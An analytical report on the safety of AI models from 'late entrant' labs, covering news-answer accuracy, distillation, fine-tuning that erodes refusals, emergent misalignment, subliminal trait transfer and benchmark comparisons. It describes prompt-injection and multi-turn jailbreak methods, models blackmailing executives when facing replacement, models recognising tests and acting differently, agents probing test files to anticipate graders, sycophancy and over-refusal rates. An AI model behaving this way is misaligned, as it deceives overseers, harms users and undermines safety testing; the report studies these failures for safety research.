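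In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of all four assistants 30 common questions in 14 languages. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

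| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue, but none with sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The last column is the first minus the second. Copilot and ChatGPT are almost level overall, and with about 675 answers each, a one-point gap could easily be chance, though the nine-point gap in sourcing probably isn't. Copilot supported its claims better than ChatGPT did, but a larger share of its answers had serious problems only in areas other than sourcing. That doesn't prove Copilot was worse in all those areas, because some of ChatGPT's badly sourced answers will also have had other faults.

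The near-tie overall is weak evidence of an inherited error rate. The two products had different strengths but similar totals, and Perplexity's total wasn't far away either. The sourcing result is more informative because sourcing depends a good deal on how a product searches and attaches links to claims, and Microsoft could work on both without changing OpenAI's model.

The results on the hardest questions also suggest that search contributes to the errors. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A model can learn the World Cup answer in training, but for a death toll that is still changing, it has to find a current figure and read it correctly.

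The BBC had run a smaller study some months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, while Copilot had the steepest drop in significant sourcing issues. This fits the idea that Microsoft improved the parts it controlled. But the companies may have changed models between rounds, and the BBC used the free versions of all four assistants only in the second round.

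All the assistants almost always gave an answer. Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, they declined just 17. The EBU team took this as a sign that assistants had become more willing to answer whether or not they could do it well. A licensee that wants its product to decline more often when it lacks a good answer would have to counteract the model's training or add a check that withholds poorly supported answers.

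The EBU was still relying on these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The comparison would be harder to repeat now that Microsoft uses its own models alongside OpenAI's. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how Microsoft uses its own models in those two products.

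### How Apple built Siri AI from Gemini

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is a more unusual case because Apple neither bought a finished model nor trained one alone. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published in January, the two companies promised models "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple gave details in June, when it presented five models.

In its technical account, Apple describes the five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". All of them began from a common foundation trained on the latest TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Apple then specialised each model for its job and trained it further. Two run on the user's device, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (weights), and three run on servers. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tool use, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

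At a talk for journalists, Apple's AI vice-president, Amar Subramanya, said that Apple had refined the other four models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) calls this distillation, which seems accurate, though Apple's executives did not use the word. Subramanya said only that Cloud Pro is similar in quality to Google's best, so it is unclear how much of Gemini it contains. Apple's software chief insists, in the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, that Siri uses neither Google Search nor any of the models Google deploys to its own customers.

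Siri AI is therefore partly a licensed product and partly a copy made with permission. It may have inherited some of Gemini's caution and some of its mistakes. But Apple is responsible for most of the safeguards in the table above. Apple built the "orchestrator" that chooses which model gets a request and what personal data goes with it, as well as the service that looks up current facts.

Apple also did its own safety work on the models. It has a list of sensitive subjects, trains the models to handle them in many languages, runs separate guardrail models for different languages, and hires native speakers to try to provoke bad answers. It reports "significant progress" but gives no refusal or attack success rates. It does give figures for quality, with human graders preferring AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of prompts and its predecessor's on 8.7%.

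Apple's privacy design also limits which protections can carry over. Apple promises that nobody, including Apple, can store or read the requests that its cloud models process. A guardrail model can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but neither Apple nor Google can review old conversations to find someone who spent a week splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Developers such as Anthropic use such reviews to catch misuse, and Siri's users give up some of that protection in return for privacy.

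### What Siri and Gemini do differently

Reviewers began comparing Apple's new Siri AI with Google Gemini within days of the announcement. For Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, editor Dan Grabham asked both assistants the same ten questions. They gave the same correct answers to the logic and arithmetic puzzles, and neither invented a winner for the 2034 World Cup.

Gemini gave the New York subway fare as $3.00 and cited an official notice, while Siri gave it as $2.90, which had been out of date since January. Inheritance doesn't explain a small error like this, because the supplier's product got the fare right. A more likely cause is Apple's own source of current facts, or Siri's failure to check it.

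Gemini and Siri also handled ambiguity differently. When asked about tomorrow's weather in Sydney, Gemini did not assume that the user meant Australia, while Siri gave the Australian forecast and included a note that there are other Sydneys. Grabham found Siri's answer more useful. A tester scoring caution might have preferred Gemini's, though the difference hardly matters for a weather forecast.

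The larger differences involve personal data. For Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026), Dhruv Bhutani asked both assistants to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text message, check its opening hours and arrange lunch. Siri did it on the first attempt. Gemini could not find the message or a test invitation that Bhutani had emailed as a substitute. The two performed about equally well at describing what was on the screen and following a rambling conversation, and Gemini was clearly better at images.

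Later reviews describe a similar split. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) prefers Siri for everyday use because it works better with other companies' apps. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* (2026) praises Apple for hiding the choice of model from the user.

None of these reviewers set out to measure safety. They tried a few tasks, mostly once and often on unfinished software, and didn't ask for anything dangerous. Siri's success with the lunch invitation raises a safety question they didn't address. An assistant that can search every message on a phone can also find a malicious one that contains instructions planted for it to follow. Gemini's failure to find the email was annoying, but the same failure would have kept it from finding a malicious message. A fair comparison of harm would have to give both assistants equal access.

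Comparing Copilot with ChatGPT, or Siri with Gemini, does not isolate the effect of the shared model, because the products in each pair also differ in model version, extra training, instructions, search, tools and filters. When their results match, the shared model may be the reason, or the differences may have cancelled out. To separate the causes, someone would have to run one model under both companies' instructions and tools, then swap the model and keep the rest fixed. The companies could do this themselves, but outsiders rarely have the necessary access.

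### What fine-tuning does to refusals

When a licensee fine-tunes a model, it changes the weights that produce the model's refusals. Researchers can isolate this effect far better by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning than by comparing products.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper that alarmed people by showing that further training can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it. The researchers took GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, and Meta's Llama 2, and trained them further on harmless public collections of instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After training on one popular collection, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama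 2.

Fine-tuning probably weakens safeguards because it rewards a model for doing the new task well. If every example shows a helpful answer, the training does nothing to maintain refusals, and some of the changes that make the model more obliging will erode them. Qi and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the new data helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour. When they trained on a small number of deliberately harmful examples instead, the safeguards mostly failed.

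Those models are old, and developers have since added checks to their fine-tuning services, but the weakness remains. In *A one-prompt attack that breaks LLM safety alignment* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft weakened the safeguards of 15 open-weight models with very little further training. For one of OpenAI's downloadable models, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 93%. This was a deliberate attack, so it is better evidence of what a hostile user of open weights could do than of what would happen to a careful licensee.

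Fine-tuning can also add faults that the original model didn't have. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the wider effect disappeared, which suggests the model had learned something about intent as well as code.

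This matters more for severe risk than for everyday reliability. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork will probably notice if the model starts making mistakes with it. The bank is much less likely to notice that the model has become more willing to help someone make a poison, because no customer asks and nobody at the bank tests for it. A licensee that assumes the supplier's safety tests still apply after fine-tuning is relying on tests of an effectively different model.

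### What distillation copies

What a distilled model (the student) learns depends mainly on the questions its developer asks the stronger model (the teacher). If the questions are all about mathematics and programming, the training data contains few examples of when to refuse. If they include dangerous requests and the developer keeps the teacher's refusals in the data, the student can learn to refuse them too.

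A developer that is short of time has a reason to leave refusals out of its training data, since they teach no skills. DeepSeek's distilled models of early 2025 give some idea of the effect on safety. The Chinese company made them by training existing models from Meta and Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from.

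That result has two possible explanations. The students may have picked up R1's weaknesses, since R1 was itself less safe than OpenAI's comparable o3-mini. Or the further training itself may have weakened their refusals, since Qi and colleagues found that almost any kind of further training can do this. In either case, the students lost at least some of the effect of Meta's safety training, even though they started from Meta's weights.

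Distillation can transfer safety when a developer aims for it. In a common arrangement, a guard model checks the main model's answers, but running both models takes too much memory for a phone. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) instead trains a "soft prompt", a short string of learned numbers placed before each request, to make the main model behave as the pair would.

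The researchers tried this on four small models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. On two of them, Gemma and the larger Llama model, the safety score improved by 20% with less than 10% more computing and less than 1% more memory. The training data contained none of the adversarial prompts later used in testing, so the improvement wasn't just the result of memorisation. The gains did depend on the training data, and were smaller with a different collection.

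This is encouraging for a company like Apple, which wants small models on its devices and has its supplier's consent. It is less encouraging for a company that copies a model in secret. Such a company could in principle copy the model's refusals too, but it would have to use some of its limited access on requests that the provider is likely to flag.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a developer can't filter out a teacher model's faults and keep its skills by reading through the data first.

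Researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't simply numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the copy chose the owl about 12% of the time when asked for its favourite animal. Afterwards it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, although nothing in its training data mentioned animals. Copies trained on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls did not change in this way.

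The researchers repeated the test with a teacher model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, as in *Emergent Misalignment*. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. The original model gave none, and the comparison students gave fewer than 1%.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on some input now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J measures how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error and a step size η, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap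 between that movement and the teacher's is

ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. So imitation on any input, even a list of numbers, pulls the student towards the teacher's whole change or leaves it where it was. It never pulls the student away. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers only small training steps, and real training takes many large ones, but it still helps show which late entrants should worry. A Chinese developer that trains its own base model and then distils Claude starts from different weights, so it should be fairly safe from this channel. A licensee that fine-tunes a supplier's model on that same model's outputs is much more exposed. Apple could be too, if the shared base of its models came from Gemini.

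Using different base models may not fully prevent the transfer of traits, though. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to more realistic data and passed hidden preferences between different models, even when every example was paraphrased. That work studied deliberate poisoning, and it remains unclear how often traits pass this way by accident in the large, mixed data that companies use. Developers are less likely to miss these traits if they test the finished student model as well as the data.

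### The dispute over Chinese copies

The US agencies' accusation of September 2026 was mainly about competition. The agencies named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

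Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). They have a point about the technique, since Apple also refined its models on Gemini's outputs. The main difference is that Google agreed to it.

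The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible for the largest companies, which train their own base models and publish extensive research, but outsiders can't see the training data that would settle the question.

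Anthropic argued that models made through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The experiments partly support this. Refusals don't transfer automatically, and a student model may learn to write software from Claude without learning to refuse harmful requests. However, Anthropic sells competing products, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. A missing safeguard also isn't necessarily permanent, because the company that makes the copy can do its own safety training if it chooses to take the time.

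### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, when it would otherwise have scored 90.5%.

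That is a real but modest sacrifice for a company that competes on capability. The previous model scored 33%, and the new one scored 48 points higher. Without the removal, the gain would have been 57.5 points. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the gain and still released a model much better at hacking than the previous one. The method may not be able to reduce hacking ability much further, since finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one.

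When a company releases a model's weights, as Moonshot did with this model in November, removing dangerous material from the training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing, but it is harder to teach it knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added at the end of training, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

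O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Filtering may also be easier for biology than for hacking, because biology depends more on specialised facts that a developer can identify and remove. At 81%, Kimi K3.1 Pro evidently kept most of the relevant skill.

Moonshot has been accused of copying American models, yet it accepted a lower score for the sake of safety and published that score. This makes it difficult to treat distillation as a sign of general carelessness.

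### Microsoft's rule against distillation

Microsoft, by contrast, promotes its models as built without copying those of other labs. When it launched seven models in June, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, "We don't distill from other labs". Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that a model trained to imitate another is tied to that model's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. It adds that a company can't fully understand or improve a model's behaviour if it can't account for what shaped that behaviour.

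The second argument is a good one for safety. If a distilled model develops an odd habit, its developer may be unable to tell whether the habit came from the teacher, because it can't inspect the teacher's training. Microsoft can at least search its own data. The policy also removes the most direct route by which another lab's faults could reach Microsoft. Faults could still arrive through the public web, which now contains a great deal of text written by other companies' models, and a developer would have to filter that out separately.

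The fear of hidden traits is a weaker reason for the policy. Microsoft trains from its own starting weights, so even without the policy, the basic effect described in *Subliminal Learning* would probably not have passed a rival model's preference for owls to Microsoft's models. They would have been more exposed to visible faults, such as a teacher model's confident wrong answers, which a student model copies because they look like good ones.

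This independence means Microsoft can't use well-judged refusals from Claude or GPT as training examples, so its own staff have to decide which requests the models should refuse and produce the training signal. Microsoft AI says the reward system for MAI-Thinking-1 counts both helping with a dangerous request and refusing a reasonable one as defects, weighted by how severe the harm could be. The model learns this in the same process as coding and mathematics, so that safety training keeps pace with capability.

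This is a sensible design, and it could make the model refuse less often for silly reasons. But it depends on Microsoft having judged the harms correctly, and Microsoft has less experience running its own general-purpose models than OpenAI or Anthropic. Distilling a model from one of theirs would have passed on some of that experience. Safety tests are needed to establish how well MAI models resist misuse, because a company can train a model carefully without help and still get it wrong.

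Microsoft's rule covers only what goes into its models, and the company has loosened its control over what happens to them afterwards. Suleyman announced in June that outside developers would be able to tune the weights of the MAI models for the first time. Microsoft also offers a service that trains the models further on records of a customer's own work. Those customers become licensees, and each will need to check whether its model still refuses the requests Microsoft trained it to refuse.

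## Safety test results of late entrants' models beside the leaders'

The most direct way to compare late entrants with frontier labs is to give their models the same safety tests. By mid-2026, some late entrants' models matched the leaders' on many of these tests, and models from Google, one of the leaders, did badly on several. But a good score can mislead, because developers can train a model on the kinds of question a test contains, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

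### What the main tests measure

Some safety tests check whether a model will help with something its developer forbids, such as a cyberattack. Testers usually disguise the request, for instance as research for a novel, and a disguise that works is called a jailbreak.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for a user. Testers count how often the agent obeys, for example by sending money to the attacker.

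MASK, a common test of honesty, checks what a model says in neutral conditions and then gives it a reason to say something else. A model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its earlier answer, but not if it gives the same wrong answer both times, so a good MASK score is little evidence of everyday accuracy.

Agentic Misalignment, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, measures the share of runs in which a model does something harmful under pressure. The model acts as an agent in a fictional company and receives information such as the company's plan to replace it. In the best-known scenario, it can blackmail an executive.

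A model that refused everything would pass the harmful-request tests but be useless. Testers therefore also measure the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines.

### Muse Spark in April and July

Meta is the most informative late entrant to study because it tested two versions of Muse Spark three months apart. The scores below come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which compares version 1.0 (April) and version 1.1 (July) with three leading models. Lower is better in every row except MASK.

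| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | Google Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 (jailbreaks) | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 51.0% |
| FORTRESS (harmful requests, risk score) | 20.2 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 29.8 |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| SWE-PI Agent (prompt injection in coding) | No result | 24.2% | 51.5% | 1.5% | 91.9% |
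| MASK (honest answers, higher is better) | 89.1% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 94.4% | 40.5% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing when it should object) | 57.9% | 49.2% | 45.5% | 32.4% | 65.6% |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful actions) | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| OR-Bench (false refusals) | 8.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

In April, Muse Spark was clearly behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful action. By July it had caught up on most of these measures. StrongREJECT v2, Meta's adaptation of an academic test, covers 202 forbidden behaviours. It starts with a plain request, then tries tricks devised by people, and finally has another AI model attack the target over several turns. The attacks succeeded on 51 of the 202 behaviours against Muse Spark 1.0 and on one against version 1.1.

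Meta's commentary on that test says Muse is level with Claude and ahead of GPT-5.5, but its chart shows Muse level with GPT-5.5 and ahead of Claude. Meta may have swapped the two rivals' scores, though this hardly affects Muse's improvement.

A change in grading affected some of the published figures. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave version 1.0 an attack success rate of 44.6% on the same test. Meta then improved its AI grader, which had been counting some failed attacks as successes, and the rate for the unchanged model fell to 25.2%. Comparing April's 44.6% with July's 0.5% would therefore overstate Muse's improvement by about 19 points.

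Muse still trailed on several measures in July. It was more likely than GPT-5.5 or Claude to agree with users when it should have objected. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out openly malicious tasks, its harm score was 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude. Claude also refused 37.5% of the harmless tasks in that test, while Muse refused 16.5%, so part of Claude's advantage came from refusing more tasks of all kinds.

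The biggest gap was in SWE-PI Agent, a test Meta built to imitate ordinary programming work. The attacker plants instructions in documentation that a coding agent normally reads, and tries to make the agent leak a secret key. With one attempt, the attack worked 24.2% of the time on Muse and 1.5% on Claude. With up to five attempts, the rates were 68.2% and 8.3%. For a company that lets an agent work on code from the internet, this result matters more than the near-perfect StrongREJECT score.

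Excluding the older version of Muse, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst result in every row except false refusals. Google is one of the richest companies and has worked on AI for longer than Meta's current team, so neither money nor experience guarantees a safe model. Meta switched off rivals' optional safety filters where their providers allowed it, so Google's finished products may do better than these scores. Gemini refused the fewest harmless requests, but Claude's rate was nearly as low, so a model can be helpful without being easy to attack.

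On severe risks, version 1.1 was more capable and refused more often. Its success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 65.4% to 92.9% in the three months, and Meta could no longer rule out that the model would be high-risk for cyberattacks without protections. In a private test of cyber misuse, attackers got forbidden help from Muse 2.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% to 42.5% for the three rivals. Muse also refused 97.7% of dangerous requests in a biology test, compared with 94.9% for Claude, 69.2% for GPT-5.5 and 57.7% for Gemini.

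The cyber result makes Muse look somewhat better than it is. Meta decided what counted as misuse, and other companies may deliberately answer some of the same questions because security professionals need the answers. Muse also refused 5.7% of the harmless cyber requests, while no rival refused more than 2.2%.

### Whether Meta fixed the model or trained for the tests

The optimistic explanation for Muse's progress is that a rich late entrant can fix known faults quickly. Meta had published a list of its model's weaknesses in April and had the staff and computing power to work on them. The leaders had already shown that low scores were possible, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scoring 0.0% on Agentic Misalignment in April.

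A less flattering explanation is that Meta trained Muse to pass these particular tests. Agentic Misalignment and AgentDojo are public, and StrongREJECT v2 is Meta's own. Meta used adversarial training, attacking the model and then training it to resist those attacks. This improves safety much less if the model learns to recognise only the usual attacks rather than harmful requests in general.

Tests whose questions Meta didn't have can help separate the two explanations. The security firm Gray Swan ran its own private set of prompt-injection attacks on both versions. With one attempt per target, the success rate fell from 6.1% to 0.3%, a 95% reduction, about the same as on AgentDojo. That is good evidence of a real improvement. But an attacker who made 100 attempts per target still got through to 23.8% of them, down from 66.6%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

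FORTRESS gives weaker support. Muse's risk score fell by 39%, from 20.2 to 12.3, while its StrongREJECT rate fell by 98%. The two scores measure slightly different things, but a gap this large suggests that some of the StrongREJECT improvement was specific to that test. Scale AI ran the private part of FORTRESS, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, so the testing was less independent than it looks.

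SWE-PI shows the same pattern. No attack on Muse succeeded in its 21 short, artificial coding tasks, but nearly a quarter succeeded at the first attempt in its 50 longer tasks from real software projects. Muse therefore seems to have become safer in general, with the largest gains in situations that resemble a test. The same may well be true of the leaders, who have had access to the public tests for longer. Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company in summer 2026 despite its good scores.

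### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt good scores. Apollo Research, a safety lab that Meta invited to test version 1.0, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model.

Meta followed up and found that awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three involved dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. The problem occurred mostly in outside evaluations whose materials were public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in its training data.

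The problem persisted in July. In about 79% of its runs on Agentic Misalignment, Muse version 1.1 wrote that it might be in a test, and it behaved measurably differently in those runs. Muse improved most on this test, so the fall from 47.7% to 1.1% deserves some suspicion.

The model's stated awareness of being tested can explain only part of the difference. Even if all the harmful actions had occurred in the 21% of runs that didn't mention a test, the rate in those runs would have been about 5% (1.1 divided by 0.21), still far below 47.7%. Meta's breakdown is confusing because it gives a harmful-action rate of about 4% for the runs in which the model was aware. At that rate, those runs alone would push the overall figure above 3%, not 1.1%. The 4% may belong to the other runs, which would fit the total.

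The calculation covers only what the model wrote down. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Meta accepts that stated awareness is a minimum for actual awareness. This is less of a concern in the dangerous-capability tests, where version 1.1 mentioned being tested in only 2.2% of runs on average. Its results there were also in line with its general knowledge, so it probably wasn't hiding what it could do.

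Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested because the test is badly made. Meta built SAVE-Bench to check whether coding agents warn users about hidden risks, and the agents recognised the test in about 30% of early runs. The cause was a bug that put a stray command into their instructions. Agents investigated the command, found the test's files and in some cases tried to work out how the grader would score them. After Meta fixed the bug, Muse voiced suspicion that it was being tested in only 6 of 321 runs.

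### Grok and Qwen in outsiders' tests

Outside testers are a better source for xAI and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies' practices and also collects scores from May 2026 for Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. It has none for Muse Spark, probably because Meta did not open the model to outside developers until July.

Two of the tests come from Stanford's HELM project. HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful answers and social bias, and AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs a dashboard with six harder tests, including attacks on agents and expert questions about dangerous viruses.

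| Test | Grok 4.3 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Dangerous virology questions (lower is better) | 43.9 | 99.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 |
| Attacks on agents (lower is better) | 90.1 | No result | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
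| Dashboard average without the agent test (lower is better) | 38.5 | 56.3 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 55.6 |

Qwen has no result for attacks on agents, so the last row averages the five tests that all the models took. Google's HELM Safety figure leaves out a bias test on which the index shows a score of exactly zero, which is presumably a technical fault. On the four remaining tests, Grok averages about 0.94 and Gemini 0.87. Google's AIR-Bench average can't be right, because it is lower than all four of the category scores it covers. The true figure is probably between 0.81 and 0.85.

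Qwen's results show why everyday harms and severe risks need separate answers. It had the best HELM Safety score of the five and tied with Claude on AIR-Bench, so Alibaba has evidently taught it to refuse ordinary harmful requests. But it did almost as badly as possible on the virology questions, which are much closer to what a person planning a biological attack would need. Gemini did equally badly and GPT-5.5 didn't do well either, so this weakness isn't limited to late entrants.

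These scores are also for a model that Alibaba keeps on its own servers, but Alibaba has released the weights of other Qwen models without any protection against fine-tuning that removes refusals.

Grok nearly matched Claude on virology and beat GPT-5.5 on the average of the five shared tests, but it was weak against attacks on agents, where its score of 90.1 was about twice as bad as Claude's and GPT-5.5's. It also lied under pressure more often than GPT-5.5, with a MASK failure rate of 48.3% compared with 9.9%, although Gemini's rate was worse at 53.8%.

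An earlier Grok model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did far worse against determined attackers. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) scores each model by its safety under the worst attack. GPT-5.2 stayed safe 82% of the time, Doubao 1.8 (from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent) 12%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 4%. The most effective attacks split a harmful aim into innocent-looking steps over a long conversation, according to the report's project page.

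The type of attack can matter as much as the model. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the network company Cisco, tested leading closed models with single requests and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. In April, Muse Spark 1.0 did about as well as GPT-5.4 against single requests but worse in longer exchanges. A good HELM score mostly reflects single requests, so it is weak evidence of how well a model will resist someone who keeps trying.

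xAI and Alibaba have both released newer models since May, so these results describe how their models stood then. They do rule out a simple ranking in which every late entrant is below every leader.

### Microsoft's own tests, and the lack of results for Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the nine companies in the index. The main evidence for Microsoft is Microsoft AI's own technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which gives attack success rates for about 9,500 jailbreak attempts.

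| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple disguises | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Combined disguises and other languages | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the answers | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first large reasoning model, was about as hard to jailbreak as the leaders' models. The rivals' scores include their providers' filters, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Microsoft. However, the leaders had already released newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, when the results came out in June. On AIR-Bench, which Microsoft ran itself, MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88.

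Microsoft AI plotted refusals of dangerous requests against helpfulness on harmless ones in eight subject areas. MAI-Thinking-1 had the better balance in five, so its safety results did not come from refusing everything.

Before release, Microsoft's testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns of conversation. Fixes during development cut the success of attacks by about 22% overall in the areas Microsoft considered most urgent. Separate testing by Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contractors found two larger weaknesses. The model was vulnerable to a known automated attack that keeps refining its request, and it gave answers in less common languages, such as Yoruba, Burmese and Khmer, that it reliably refused to give in English.

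Researchers had described both kinds of attack by 2024. Microsoft trained its model without copying anyone else's, yet the model had faults that other companies' models already had. This supports the view that developers run into the same problems because they use similar methods. But Microsoft also knew what to look for, and it found and reduced both weaknesses before release. More training data lowered the automated attack's success rate to the level of leading models and closed much of the language gap.

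Microsoft's tests did not cover dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the main round of red-teaming excluded agents that use tools. The model's catalogue page, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that Microsoft has not evaluated it for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without human oversight. Microsoft therefore has no counterpart to Muse's prompt-injection scores, and it published much less than Meta did on severe risk.

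The missing agent tests matter more now that Microsoft sells models for agent work. In November, Microsoft AI presented new coding and cybersecurity models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) and promised that customers could afford to run agents day and night.

There is even less to compare for Amazon. In 2025 it published an assessment of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and concluded that the model was safe to release. The assessment shows that Amazon tested for severe risks under its own rules, but not how Nova compares with Claude, which Amazon sells on the same cloud service.

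### Admitting ignorance

The fault users are most likely to meet is a confident wrong answer. In Artificial Analysis's autumn 2026 tests, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Argon, and there was a similar gap between two other leading models. On questions they could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 50% of the time at maximum effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% at high effort.

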